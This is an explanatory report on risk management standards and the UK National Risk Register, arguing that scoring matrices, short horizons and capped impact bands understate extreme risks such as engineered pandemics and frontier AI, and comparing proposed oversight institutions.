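# Risk management standards as a model for governing extreme risks from emerging technologies

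## What does risk management consist of, and what makes a risk extreme?

Risk management is the routine organisations use to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, decide how much risk to accept, and act on any risk above that level. Banks, airlines, chemical companies and nuclear operators all practise some version of it. Since 2021 researchers and parliamentary committees, chiefly in Britain, have argued that governments should apply the same discipline to extreme risks. These are possible events that could kill or harm people on a national or global scale, up to human extinction, even if they are unlikely. Examples include an engineered pandemic and the loss of human control over advanced AI. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) also proposed that the UK become a global leader in resilience to such risks.

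### The ISO 31000 process

The usual reference point is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are whatever the organisation is pursuing, so even an unexpected fall in the price of raw materials counts as a risk. Safety engineers use a narrower definition, set out in ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which risk means the probability and severity of harm to people. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this definition for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two definitions lead to different assessments whenever a company can meet its objectives while endangering somebody else.

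To illustrate the process, suppose a company stores liquefied chlorine, which turns into a poisonous gas if it escapes, at a plant one kilometre from a town. The figures in this example are invented.

The company begins with scope, context and criteria. It decides what it is examining (the tanks and the road tankers that fill them), looks at its surroundings (the town, the law, the prevailing wind) and sets how much risk it will take. For example, it might decide that gas should reach the town no more than once in 100,000 years. This is an acceptance criterion, a rule set in advance about how much of a risk is tolerable. Setting it in advance matters because people who have already built a plant and measured its risk will be tempted to pick a limit that the plant passes. ISO lets organisations amend their criteria as circumstances change, which is sensible but does not remove that temptation.

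The next step is to identify the risks. Engineers often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which they apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of the process to find possible deviations, such as no flow through a pipe or more pressure in a tank. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. Here they find that the hose between tanker and tank could burst during unloading. They enter this in a risk register, a running list of risks, and the company names a risk owner. The ISO vocabulary, which India has issued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines a risk owner as someone with "the accountability and authority to manage risk", so a safety officer who will be blamed for a burst hose but cannot stop a delivery does not qualify.

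Analysis puts a size on the danger. Suppose a hose bursts once in 50 years, the automatic shut-off valve fails on 1 occasion in 100, and the wind blows towards the town a fifth of the time. If these are independent, gas reaches the town with a yearly frequency of

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{25{,}000}.$$

This works because hoses burst often enough for people to have counted the failures. ISO acknowledges in three short sentences that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that a combination of techniques generally helps.

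Evaluation compares that result with the criterion. Once in 25,000 years is four times as often as the criterion allows. The company could study the risk further, reconsider its objectives, or proceed to treatment, the step that changes the risk. ISO's list of treatments is broad enough that the company could close the chlorine line, replace chlorine with something harmless, make a leak less likely, make a leak less harmful (sirens, a smaller tank), buy insurance, or knowingly keep the risk. Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer, such as insurance, and risk acceptance from what they call mitigation because neither reduces harm.

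If the company fits a second valve and the two fail independently, gas would reach the town about once in 2.5 million years. But if a tenth of each valve's failures come from power cuts that disable both at once, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 900 rather than 1 in 10,000, and gas would reach the town about once in 230,000 years. That still meets the criterion, but it is more than ten times as often as the first calculation suggested. ISO warns that controls may not have the effect their designers assumed, and that treatments can create new risks. For instance, a company that shrinks its tank will need more deliveries, and so will connect the hose more often.

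Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. According to a note in the ISO vocabulary, it "can contain unidentified risk". The 1 in 230,000 figure covers burst hoses but not whatever the engineers failed to think of.

Monitoring and communication continue throughout the process. Staff test the valves, log near misses and revise the estimates. The company communicates internally and with people who live near the plant, whose views ISO wants it to consider when it sets its criteria. Organisations go through the steps repeatedly, and much of the value comes from this repetition. The first estimate of how often a valve fails is usually poor, but later estimates, based on years of tests, are better.

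### What a standard can guarantee

A company that does all this cannot get a certificate for it, since ISO states that ISO 31000 offers guidance and cannot be used for certification. The company could accept one release from the plant every ten years and still go through every step, provided it consulted the right people and broke no law. An outsider can therefore learn something about how a company thinks from its claim to follow ISO 31000, but almost nothing about how safe the plant is. ISO is also revising the standard, and opened a ballot on a committee draft of the third edition in January 2026.

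Management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, set requirements for how an organisation runs itself (who holds which responsibility, what staff must record, how managers review it). An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The certificate is evidence that the system existed and that people were following it at the time of the audit. It does not guarantee results, so a firm with a certified information-security system can still lose its customers' data.

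Only a technical safety standard specifies the result that must be achieved. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This kind of standard comes closest to what the public would mean by "safe". Engineers can't confirm such a low probability by observation, because a single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. They have to derive it from the failure rates of parts, much as in the chlorine example, so the guarantee is only as good as those rates and the assumptions used to combine them. It also holds only for the intended use. An industry needs decades of data and a fairly stable product before it can write a standard like this.

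### The three lines of defence

The owner of the burst-hose risk is probably the production manager, who also has output targets to meet. Because these duties conflict, organisations commonly divide the work among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from an international committee of bank supervisors, describes the version for banks. The business units are the first line, and they take risks and are responsible for managing them. A risk management function and compliance staff form the second line. The risk management function measures risk across the whole firm, monitors limits and challenges the business units. Internal auditors are the third line, and they check whether the other two are doing what they claim. At the chlorine plant, the three lines would be the production manager, the safety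 department, and an audit team that checks whether the valve tests took place.

The safety department may know most about a risk, but if it owned the risk it would have to judge its own decisions. The Basel Committee gives the example of a bank's Chief Risk Officer, the senior official who runs the risk function. This officer sometimes sits on the committee that approves loans and learns a lot there, but if a loan later looks dangerous, the officer has to criticise a decision that he or she helped to make. Some banks have therefore found it better to give the officer a veto but no power to approve. Two other rules follow the same reasoning. A Chief Risk Officer should not run anything that earns revenue, and risk staff who come from a business unit should not oversee activities they used to run.

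A second reason is that once the safety department is responsible for the risk of a burst hose, the production manager can stop paying attention to it, despite deciding each day whether to unload a tanker in a hurry. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional association, insists that the people who run the operation remain responsible for managing risk, even where the law requires a separate risk function.

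The auditors report separately because the risk function, though independent of the business units, is still part of management. In the IIA's model it is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines. The board therefore hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and can meet the auditor without executives present. Assurance is an independent check that risks are being managed as claimed. Auditors may not give it on anything they recently ran themselves, so someone from outside has to do it.

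The IIA has dropped "defence" from the model's name and lets an organisation blend the first two roles, whereas the Basel Committee accepts an overlapping Chief Risk Officer role only where it is unavoidable, as in a small bank. For risks that allow no second try, the stricter version looks like the better starting point. In both versions, all three groups work for the same organisation, so if the board itself wants to gamble, the auditors can do little more than warn it. How well the arrangement has worked for banks is a separate question, as is whether it would suit a state. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021) sets out a plan to rebuild British government risk management along these lines.

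### What sets extreme risks apart

Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes extreme risks as "high-impact threats that have a potentially global reach". His plan also covers the British electricity grid, so a risk of harm across a single nation evidently qualifies too. The most severe extreme risks are existential catastrophes, from which there would be no recovery. Covid-19 was an extreme event but far from an existential one.

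The ISO process can still work when the potential harm is very large. A dam failure could flood a city, for example, but engineers can estimate how dams fail. The process becomes hard to apply because of four other features, which ordinary risks sometimes have one at a time and extreme risks tend to have together.

One is the lack of a record. The company can look up a failure rate for a burst hose, but there are no past cases of a catastrophe caused by AI or a global pandemic from an engineered pathogen, so analysts have to rely on judgement. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 for AI whose aims conflict with ours, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes combined. He labels these rough estimates, but he can base the natural figure on a very long history of asteroids, eruptions and human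 survival. The AI figure is one careful person's opinion, and there are no past cases to settle a disagreement with someone who preferred 1 in 1,000.

Waiting for more evidence does not help much either. Suppose one expert thinks a certain catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, another thinks 1 in 1,000, and fifty years pass without it. The probability of that was 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, on the first estimate and about 95 per cent on the second. The evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.6, though the two estimates differ tenfold. Meanwhile, everyone has lived through fifty years that felt safe. If the catastrophe does happen, it settles the disagreement only after the harm is done, and an existential catastrophe would leave no one to revise the estimates. Monitoring and review, the part of the process that improves poor first estimates, therefore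 has very little evidence to use. Near misses and smaller accidents can provide some, where they exist and resemble the catastrophe.

Extreme risks can also cross borders. The chemical company can set a criterion for its own plant, and a national regulator can overrule it, but nobody has that authority over the risk of a pandemic. Ord points out that better biosecurity in other countries lowers the risk to the UK, so a British government could carry out every step of ISO 31000 faultlessly and the country could still suffer from a laboratory accident on another continent. The government can treat part of the risk at home by preparing for the consequences, but it has to persuade other states to address the rest.

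The last feature of an extreme risk is that most of the harm would fall on people outside the organisation that creates it. Imagine that the chlorine company is worth £50 million and that a bad release would do £5 billion of damage. Its shareholders can lose at most £50 million, so a precaution is worth only about a hundredth as much to them as to everybody affected. With an extreme risk that ratio can be far larger, and no insurer could cover the difference. This is a problem for ISO's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under that definition, deaths among strangers count to the extent that the organisation or the law has made their safety one of the organisation's objectives. ISO does tell organisations to weigh their obligations and the views of the people they affect, which reduces the problem, but the organisation still decides whether to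 retain a risk that others would bear. ISO is aware of the gap, as its risk management committee now has a group on societal risk management.

Ordinary risks can also have these features. Factories have always endangered their neighbours, and smoke crosses borders. But with ordinary risks, regulators can usually draw on accident statistics when they intervene, and society can survive mistakes and learn from them.

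### Why emerging technologies make it harder

Frontier AI changes while engineers study it, whereas a chemical plant stays much the same. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers assess a model early in its life, before other firms adapt it, build it into their own products and sell it in sectors the developer may not have had in mind. Many of the harms appear only at that later stage. Tests can also understate what a model will later be able to do, because testers may give it fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than its eventual users will. HAZOP also fits badly, because analysts using it ask how a process might depart from its design intent, and a general-purpose model has no single intent. Ziosi and colleagues note that such techniques were developed for bounded, predictable systems and that researchers are now trying to adapt them.

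The difficulty also affects identification, since the risks of a new capability may differ from the ones people expected, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. It affects treatment too. The chlorine company knows roughly how often a valve sticks, but many AI safeguards are so new that nobody has a comparable failure rate for them. Even a company that has listed its risks correctly therefore cannot estimate its residual risk with much confidence.

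A government that wants its own estimate of the risk from frontier AI has to get much of the evidence from the companies whose products it is assessing. A chemical inspector can know as much about chlorine as the company does, but frontier AI developers run most of the tests on their models, see how customers use them and choose what to publish. Ziosi and colleagues find that public reports of safety evaluations are short on detail. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but many depend on voluntary reports, so they may capture the incidents that drew attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

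## How does a government assess national risks, and why do extreme risks drop out?

The British government assesses national risks using a version of the ISO steps. Officials identify risks, describe each one as a scenario, estimate its likelihood and impact, and compare the results on a chart. This produces the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the UK. The National Risk Register (NRR) is its public version. The government first published a register in 2008, but the register has followed the structure and method of the classified assessment only since the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023). The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026.

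The method can include extreme risks, and a severe pandemic is near the top of the register. But it involves a series of choices that make sense when planning for floods and power cuts, and several of them understate the most extreme possibilities or exclude them altogether.

### How a risk gets its score

Officials begin by asking hundreds of experts in ministries, the devolved governments, intelligence agencies, universities and industry what could go wrong. In 2015, the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* included events that were "reasonably likely to happen" in the next five years and could do significant harm. Few people at the time would have called an engineered pandemic reasonably likely. Since 2023, the published test has mentioned only impact, requiring that an event do substantial damage at a national level. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*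 (UK Government, 2026) counts 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios in the current edition, for example separate entries for tidal, river and surface-water flooding. Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, reports that the government added seven risks to this edition, including interference in British democracy and cyber attacks on water and police systems, and removed the entry on disruption of Russian gas supplies.

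Each risk has an owner, usually a ministry, which scores it. Because an event such as a flood can be mild or severe, the owner first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event after setting aside highly unlikely variations. In internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials ask for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. They want every owner to use the same kind of scenario, so that nobody compares the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

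That is a sensible aim, but little of this evidence exists for extreme risks, and without it the most severe versions of those risks are the easiest to dismiss as highly unlikely.

The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents, natural hazards and disease, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change faster. The likelihood bands and impact labels below come from the 2026 edition. The bands for deaths and costs come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) and are unchanged from 2023.

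| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | Catastrophic | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

Analysts estimate the likelihood of a malicious act as a single percentage, based on the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the target. The government treats this figure as comparable with the likelihood of a flood, but this is slightly wrong because it assesses attacks over two years and floods over five. If an attack has a 4 per cent chance of happening in two years and the threat stays constant, its chance over five years is nearly 10 per cent. The attack scores 3 for likelihood, but would score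 4 if it were assessed over the same period as a flood. A deliberate release of an engineered pathogen therefore looks less likely on the chart than an equally frequent natural outbreak.

Officials score impact by seven kinds of consequence: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They concentrate on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. On the 2025 matrix, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies scores 4 for impact, one band below a failure of the British electricity grid. That score may be fair for the nuclear exchange officials had in mind, but a large nuclear war on another continent could cut harvests worldwide.

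Panels of experts from government, industry, charities and universities review the scores and point out inconsistencies and uncertainties. Officials give each score a confidence rating and plot the risks on a matrix of likelihood against impact. The 2026 matrix puts a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, at a likelihood of 5–25 per cent and a catastrophic impact.

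### The separate list of long-term risks

The register covers only acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response. Until 2020 it also covered chronic risks, long-running challenges such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government removed chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the register in 2023, arguing that emergency planners needed a list of emergencies. It promised a separate process for chronic risks.

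The UK Government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, covering 26 risks in seven themes. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote it because they thought estimates of probability and impact worked poorly for problems that are systemic and have no clear end. They reviewed the literature and had officials and academics challenge their reading of it, ran workshops to imagine how each risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect one another. The analysis is a snapshot that doesn't score the risks, and ministers plan to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament.

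This is a reasonable way to think about an ageing population, but it is less obviously suited to a risk that builds up for years and then arrives in a week. AI and engineering biology, both among the 26 risks, could be of that kind. The document gives no number that would help an official decide whether guarding against a catastrophe from either deserves more money than flood defences. Its advice to organisations running their own workshops is also mixed on extreme outcomes. Participants should reject nothing as too improbable, but if the discussion becomes very dystopian, the facilitator should ask about the upside, since the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad. That is probably true, but a group looking for extreme risks needs to spend time on unlikely cases.

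The government has since tried to connect the two lists. Under the 2026 rules, owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to them and make them worse.

### Influenza and Covid-19

An influenza pandemic had topped British lists of national risks since the swine flu outbreak of 2009. In the 2017 register, still current when Covid-19 arrived, the government described a flu pandemic in which up to half the population would fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. Covid-19 belonged under a separate entry, "emerging infectious diseases", for which the government suggested a toll of "up to 100 fatalities". By the end of 2023 the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, researchers affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, drew attention to the 100-fatality figure in work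 that Ord reprinted as an annex to his 2021 plan.

So the government had the scale about right under one heading and was wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 under the other. It argued in the 2023 register that any new respiratory virus would probably share features with flu, so a flu plan would cover much of the same ground. This is partly right, but the flu strategy assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. As Hilton and Baylon observed, it contained no plan for a lockdown, which became one of the main responses to Covid-19. They also noted that countries hit by SARS, another coronavirus, in the early 2000s had better plans.

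The Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024. Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She found that officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, influenza, and had planned for the effects of a disease while giving too little thought to preventing its spread. They had not properly considered how one risk sets off another, or how long-term problems such as poor health would leave some people more vulnerable. Their assessment was also poorly connected to the strategy meant to follow from it. Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, including what could be done to prevent each one.

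Anticipating such a disease did not require unusual foresight. SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, had appeared in 2012. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, an international comparison, ranked Britain among the best-prepared countries in the world, though it found significant weaknesses in every country. A well-regarded system had missed a disease with two recent precedents, so it is hard to be confident that it would properly assess an unprecedented danger.

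In 2023 the government said it had replaced the flu scenario with a more generic pandemic. The Cabinet Office's entry for the risk still bases the main scenario on "an influenza-like illness", with up to 840,000 deaths, and treats other pathogens as variations. Planners now have those variations, but the change is smaller than the word "generic" suggests. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) went further in June 2026, when it published its first assessment of health security risks, which includes a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus.

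### Faults in the method, and which of them the government has corrected

Hilton and Baylon thought Covid-19 was one symptom of wider faults. In their view, the NSRA left out low-probability and emerging risks, whose likelihood is hardest to estimate. They also thought officials gave too much weight to recent events, used too little outside expertise, and made comparisons misleading by describing risks according to what seemed reasonable to plan for. A House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning reached similar conclusions in its December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It criticised the short time horizon and the neglect of unlikely but severe events, chronic risks, and cascades, in which one failure causes others. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method at the government's request and recommended several scenarios for each risk, a longer time horizon,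 and closer study of how risks depend on one another.

The time horizon was the easiest of these problems to fix. In the 2022 assessment, officials extended it from two years to five for accidents and natural hazards, partly returning to earlier practice, since the 2015 register had also used five years. The government has also brought in more outsiders. It set up expert groups to review the scores by theme, and by 2025 it had asked external experts to examine the classified assessments. It now updates entries whenever the evidence changes instead of waiting for a complete reassessment. Its confidence ratings show readers which estimates are uncertain, but uncertainty does not move a risk up the ranking.

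The focus on recent events has proved harder to change. In a footnote to his plan, Ord gives the example of volcanic ash, which the government added to its national assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s already showed that such an event was likely. The 2026 edition follows a similar pattern. Its new entries include "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and a cyber attack on water infrastructure, which was prompted by reported attacks on the water sector. Officials should learn from these events, and the monitoring step is meant to help them do so. But it is a problem if risks are added mainly in response to events, because an existential catastrophe cannot be added after it happens.

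The UK government has a mixed record on assessing cascading risks. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* criticised the register, apparently the 2023 edition, for using the word "cascading" only twice. Officials have since looked more closely at one case, a failure of the water supply. They rated its impact "minor", the lowest of five bands, on the 2025 matrix, but raised it to "catastrophic", the highest, in 2026 because further analysis showed far larger effects on essential services than they had expected. If the score for such a familiar system can be this wrong, the scores for unfamiliar technologies deserve a good deal of doubt.

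The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) suggests that planning does not yet reflect even this much analysis. The committee found resilience plans "largely out of date" because they deal with single emergencies, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and not with several that happen together or trigger each other.

The government has changed its treatment of improbable events least. An event with a likelihood below 0.2 per cent can now get into the register, but the risk's owner still has to leave the "highly unlikely extremes" out of the scenario, so the entry describes a milder version. A pandemic that killed a third of the population would come under the pandemic entry, but readers would not learn from that entry that they should prepare for it.

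### What the matrix does to the largest risks

An extreme scenario that gets through all of this and reaches the matrix at full size falls in the top impact band, which begins at 1,001 deaths and has no upper limit. The government's own pandemic scenario, with 840,000 deaths, scores 5, and human extinction would get the same score.

Two invented risks show what follows. Risk A has a 3 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people in the next five years. Risk B has a 0.15 per cent chance of killing 30 million. The expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen, are

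$$A: 0.03 \times 100{,}000 = 3{,}000 \qquad B: 0.0015 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 45{,}000.$$

By this measure B is fifteen times as serious as A. But A ranks above B on the matrix, because both score 5 for impact while A scores 3 for likelihood and B scores 1. An official who funds risks in order of rank will therefore deal with A first. Uncertainty about B's probability does not justify this ranking, because even if the true probability were ten times smaller, B's expected deaths would be 4,500, still more than A's.

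The cap on the impact scale causes this misranking, and it would be easy to remove. The upper limit of each band for deaths is five times that of the band below (8, 40, 200, 1,000), and the likelihood bands also rise by factors of five. If officials continued the pattern, band 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, A would fall in band 7 and B in band 11. B would then be four bands above A for impact and two below it for likelihood, so it would correctly rank higher. Band 11 would also cover the deaths of the entire UK population, so six extra bands would be enough for any domestic catastrophe.

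The short horizon also lowers likelihood scores. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, spread evenly over the hundred years, comes to about 0.17 per cent in any five-year period, which is in the lowest likelihood band. His 1 in 10 for AI comes to about 0.5 per cent, which scores 2. An official could therefore accept Ord's figures and still rate both risks as unlikely.

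In his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because many different risks end up in the same cell or in cells whose order is unclear. The British matrix has this problem too, since in 2026 the pandemic and the failure of the water supply are in the same cell.

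Cox's more surprising result is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when the worst events are also the rarest. Take a two-by-two matrix on which probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both rates "low", and a risk above 0.5 on only one rates "medium". Suppose that every risk's probability equals 0.75 minus its severity. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 rates low, and its expected loss is 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 rates medium, although its expected loss is only 0.035. In every pair of low and medium risks that fits this equation, the low-rated risk has the larger expected loss, so a manager would do better to choose between them by tossing a coin than by following the matrix.

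National risks tend to follow that pattern, since catastrophes are rarer than train crashes. The British matrix is better than Cox's example because its bands grow by multiplication. Within its limits, one step up in deaths roughly offsets one step down in likelihood, so officials can compare risks of up to 1,000 deaths tolerably well. The matrix goes wrong mainly above that level, where all the extreme risks are.

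### The register as a planning tool

The government could answer that much of this criticism mistakes the purpose of its assessment. It describes its scenarios as an aid to planning, not a prediction of what is most likely to happen, and it has never tried to list every risk. It wants a representative set from which planners can work out the consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and interrupted services. They then build capabilities that help whatever the cause. On this view, leaving out a particular catastrophe matters little if a listed scenario would have similar consequences.

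The cap also seems less odd from a local planner's perspective. A county's emergency services would be overwhelmed well before an event killed 30 million people, so the extra rows would not change what they buy or practise. Including scenarios that nobody could cope with might even discourage people from preparing for those they could handle.

This is a good defence of the register as a handbook for local responders. It works less well when ministers use the register to divide money between risks, which the government encourages. The 2026 guide recommends the standard scales for comparing threats "accurately" and setting priorities, and it bases its list of the most significant risks on likelihood and impact. Officials should remove the cap if they want to rank risks by these scores, and otherwise use the scores only for planning.

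Shared consequences are also a poor guide to prevention, which was one of Hallett's main complaints. Extra hospital beds help after almost any disaster, but measures to stop someone from making a new pathogen do nothing about a solar storm or a flood. A government will therefore pay for those measures only if somebody has first identified that risk as worth the money. Prevention is nearly the only way to manage the risk of an existential catastrophe.

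## Which institutions have been proposed, and which exist?

In 2021 the British government assigned each risk to a ministry, known as its lead government department, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office coordinated these departments. Hilton and Baylon, in the critique that Ord reprinted, found no set process, body of expertise or oversight mechanism for making sure that departmental plans were adequate. Nobody was responsible for telling a department that its plan was bad, so it could neglect a risk for years without consequences as long as the disaster didn't happen.

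Several groups have since proposed ways to fill this gap. They disagree mainly about how much power a central overseer should have and whether someone outside government should also check the overseer.

### Ord's three lines

*Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021) sets out a detailed replacement for the UK's existing approach, including salaries. Departments would remain responsible for their own risks, a Chief Risk Officer would oversee them, and an institute outside government would audit how the risks are managed.

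The first line would consist of eight Risk Ownership Units, small teams inside departments that would manage extreme risks from day to day.

| Unit | Home | Staff | Yearly cost | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | Business department | 3 | £260,000 | tracking AI progress, recruiting technical experts |
| Biological Security | Health department | 6 | £514,000 | defences against bioweapons, screening of DNA orders |
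| Extreme Climate Change | Business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 | the roughly 5% chance of more than 6°C of warming |
| Defence and Cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 | keeping AI out of nuclear command, scenario exercises |
| Electrical Grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | 2 | £182,000 | solar storms, electromagnetic pulses, hacking |
| Extreme Risks Research | UKRI, the public research funder | 3 | £248,000 | research on AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting |
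| Extreme Risks Management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 | reform of the NSRA and of spending rules |
| International Extreme Risk Management | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 | a treaty on risks to humanity's future |

The units are meant to remedy neglect. Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer blame that neglect on the "tyranny of the urgent" and a cycle in which governments panic after a crisis and then lose interest, in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a joint note from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two other groups. Officials in a Risk Ownership Unit would have no more urgent work to distract them. The units could keep a subject on the agenda, but they could hardly stop a project that a minister favoured, because they would be small and junior. Two of the three people in the AI unit would be coordinators, one for the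 Chief Risk Officer's team and one for the rest of the department, and the head would be a Grade 6, a rank below the senior civil service.

The second line is meant to provide the missing enforcement. Its head, the Chief Risk Officer, would assign responsibility for risks to ministers and hold them to account for their response. An Office for Risk Management with ten other staff would judge whether departmental plans were adequate, train officials, and regularly assess how vulnerable the country was to each risk. These assessments would cover the strength of existing safeguards, the government's ability to manage the crisis, and how fast the danger would arrive. The government would therefore have a reason to act on a threat even when nobody could estimate its likelihood.

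This part of the plan is meant to prevent risk owners from answering to nobody and to avoid confusion over who is in charge in the first days of a crisis. The officer would not own any of the risks, and the joint note compares the role to that of an orchestra conductor.

To protect the officer from pressure, Ord borrowed a reporting structure from business. A company's Chief Risk Officer often reports to both the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee, who is usually independent. Ord's officer would report to both the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and an Oversight Committee chaired by the head of the new institute. Someone outside government would therefore hear the officer's warnings even if the Cabinet Secretary wanted to suppress them.

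That institute, the National Extreme Risks Institute, would be the third line. It would be legally independent, able to raise its own money, and staffed by a director, six subject experts and six people in research management, fundraising, communications and support. It would review the government's preparations and send recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, so that the government would not be left to assess its own work, as it largely was before Covid-19. Independence from the Treasury, though, would leave the institute dependent on donors or some other host. Dependence on a host can be dangerous, as it was for the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze that institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and it closed in 2024.

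Some parts of the plan fit together poorly. Ord would ideally make the officer's team both an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat and a public body at arm's length from ministers, but the secretariat was part of the Cabinet Office. He suggests the secretariat as a possible home for two of the eight units, although he insists that the units must not be extensions of the second line. The officer would also have to carry out the institute's recommendations while reporting to a committee led by the institute's head. The institute would therefore be auditing the results of its own advice, a conflict that internal auditors' rules are meant to prevent. Giving the committee a separate chair would remove most of this problem.

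### What £8.26 million would buy

The three lines would cost £4.12 million a year, about half of it for the units, and would employ 48 people. Ord adds £4.14 million for first actions, for a total of £8.26 million a year. Most of the extra money would pay for more staff, including 16 technical AI posts across government, a six-person team to track AI progress, a biosecurity liaison officer, and safety and cyber-security testers at the Ministry of Defence.

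Covid-19 cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, according to Ord and colleagues. Ord's £8.26 million system would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another such loss by 1 in 36,000, for example from 2 per cent to 1.997 per cent. That is a very small reduction, but the £8.26 million pays for the people who would decide what to do, and leaves out most of the measures that would lower the chance. Ord gives no figure for protecting the electricity grid, free computing power for AI safety research, or routine genetic sequencing of infections that doctors cannot diagnose. The units would have to cost these measures later, and a fair comparison with Covid-19 would have to include those costs.

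The plan was part of a larger campaign. Eleven researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021. It covered AI, biosecurity and research funding as well as risk management. The researchers asked for action within 12 months and thought tens of millions of pounds would achieve a great deal. The Centre's stated objective for risk management is to "Lead the world in the UK's approach to Risk Management". Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer put the domestic reforms first, because a government will be more persuasive in asking other countries to appoint Chief Risk Officers if it has one itself.

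### The rival designs

In its December 2021 report, which criticised the NSRA, the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. This was close to Ord's second line. The committee also wanted independent experts to audit the government's work, but it did not adopt Ord's eight units.

*Managing extreme risks*, a 2022 paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, kept the three lines of defence but assigned them to different people and bodies. For the first line, it recommended making permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, explicitly responsible for contingency planning. A permanent secretary can move staff and money, which the head of a three-person unit cannot. For the second line, it favoured strengthening the existing Cabinet Office team and giving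 it the power to assess departments before a crisis. It also called for a new cabinet committee under a powerful minister. For the third line, it suggested only that the government consider an external body modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility and the Climate Change Committee.

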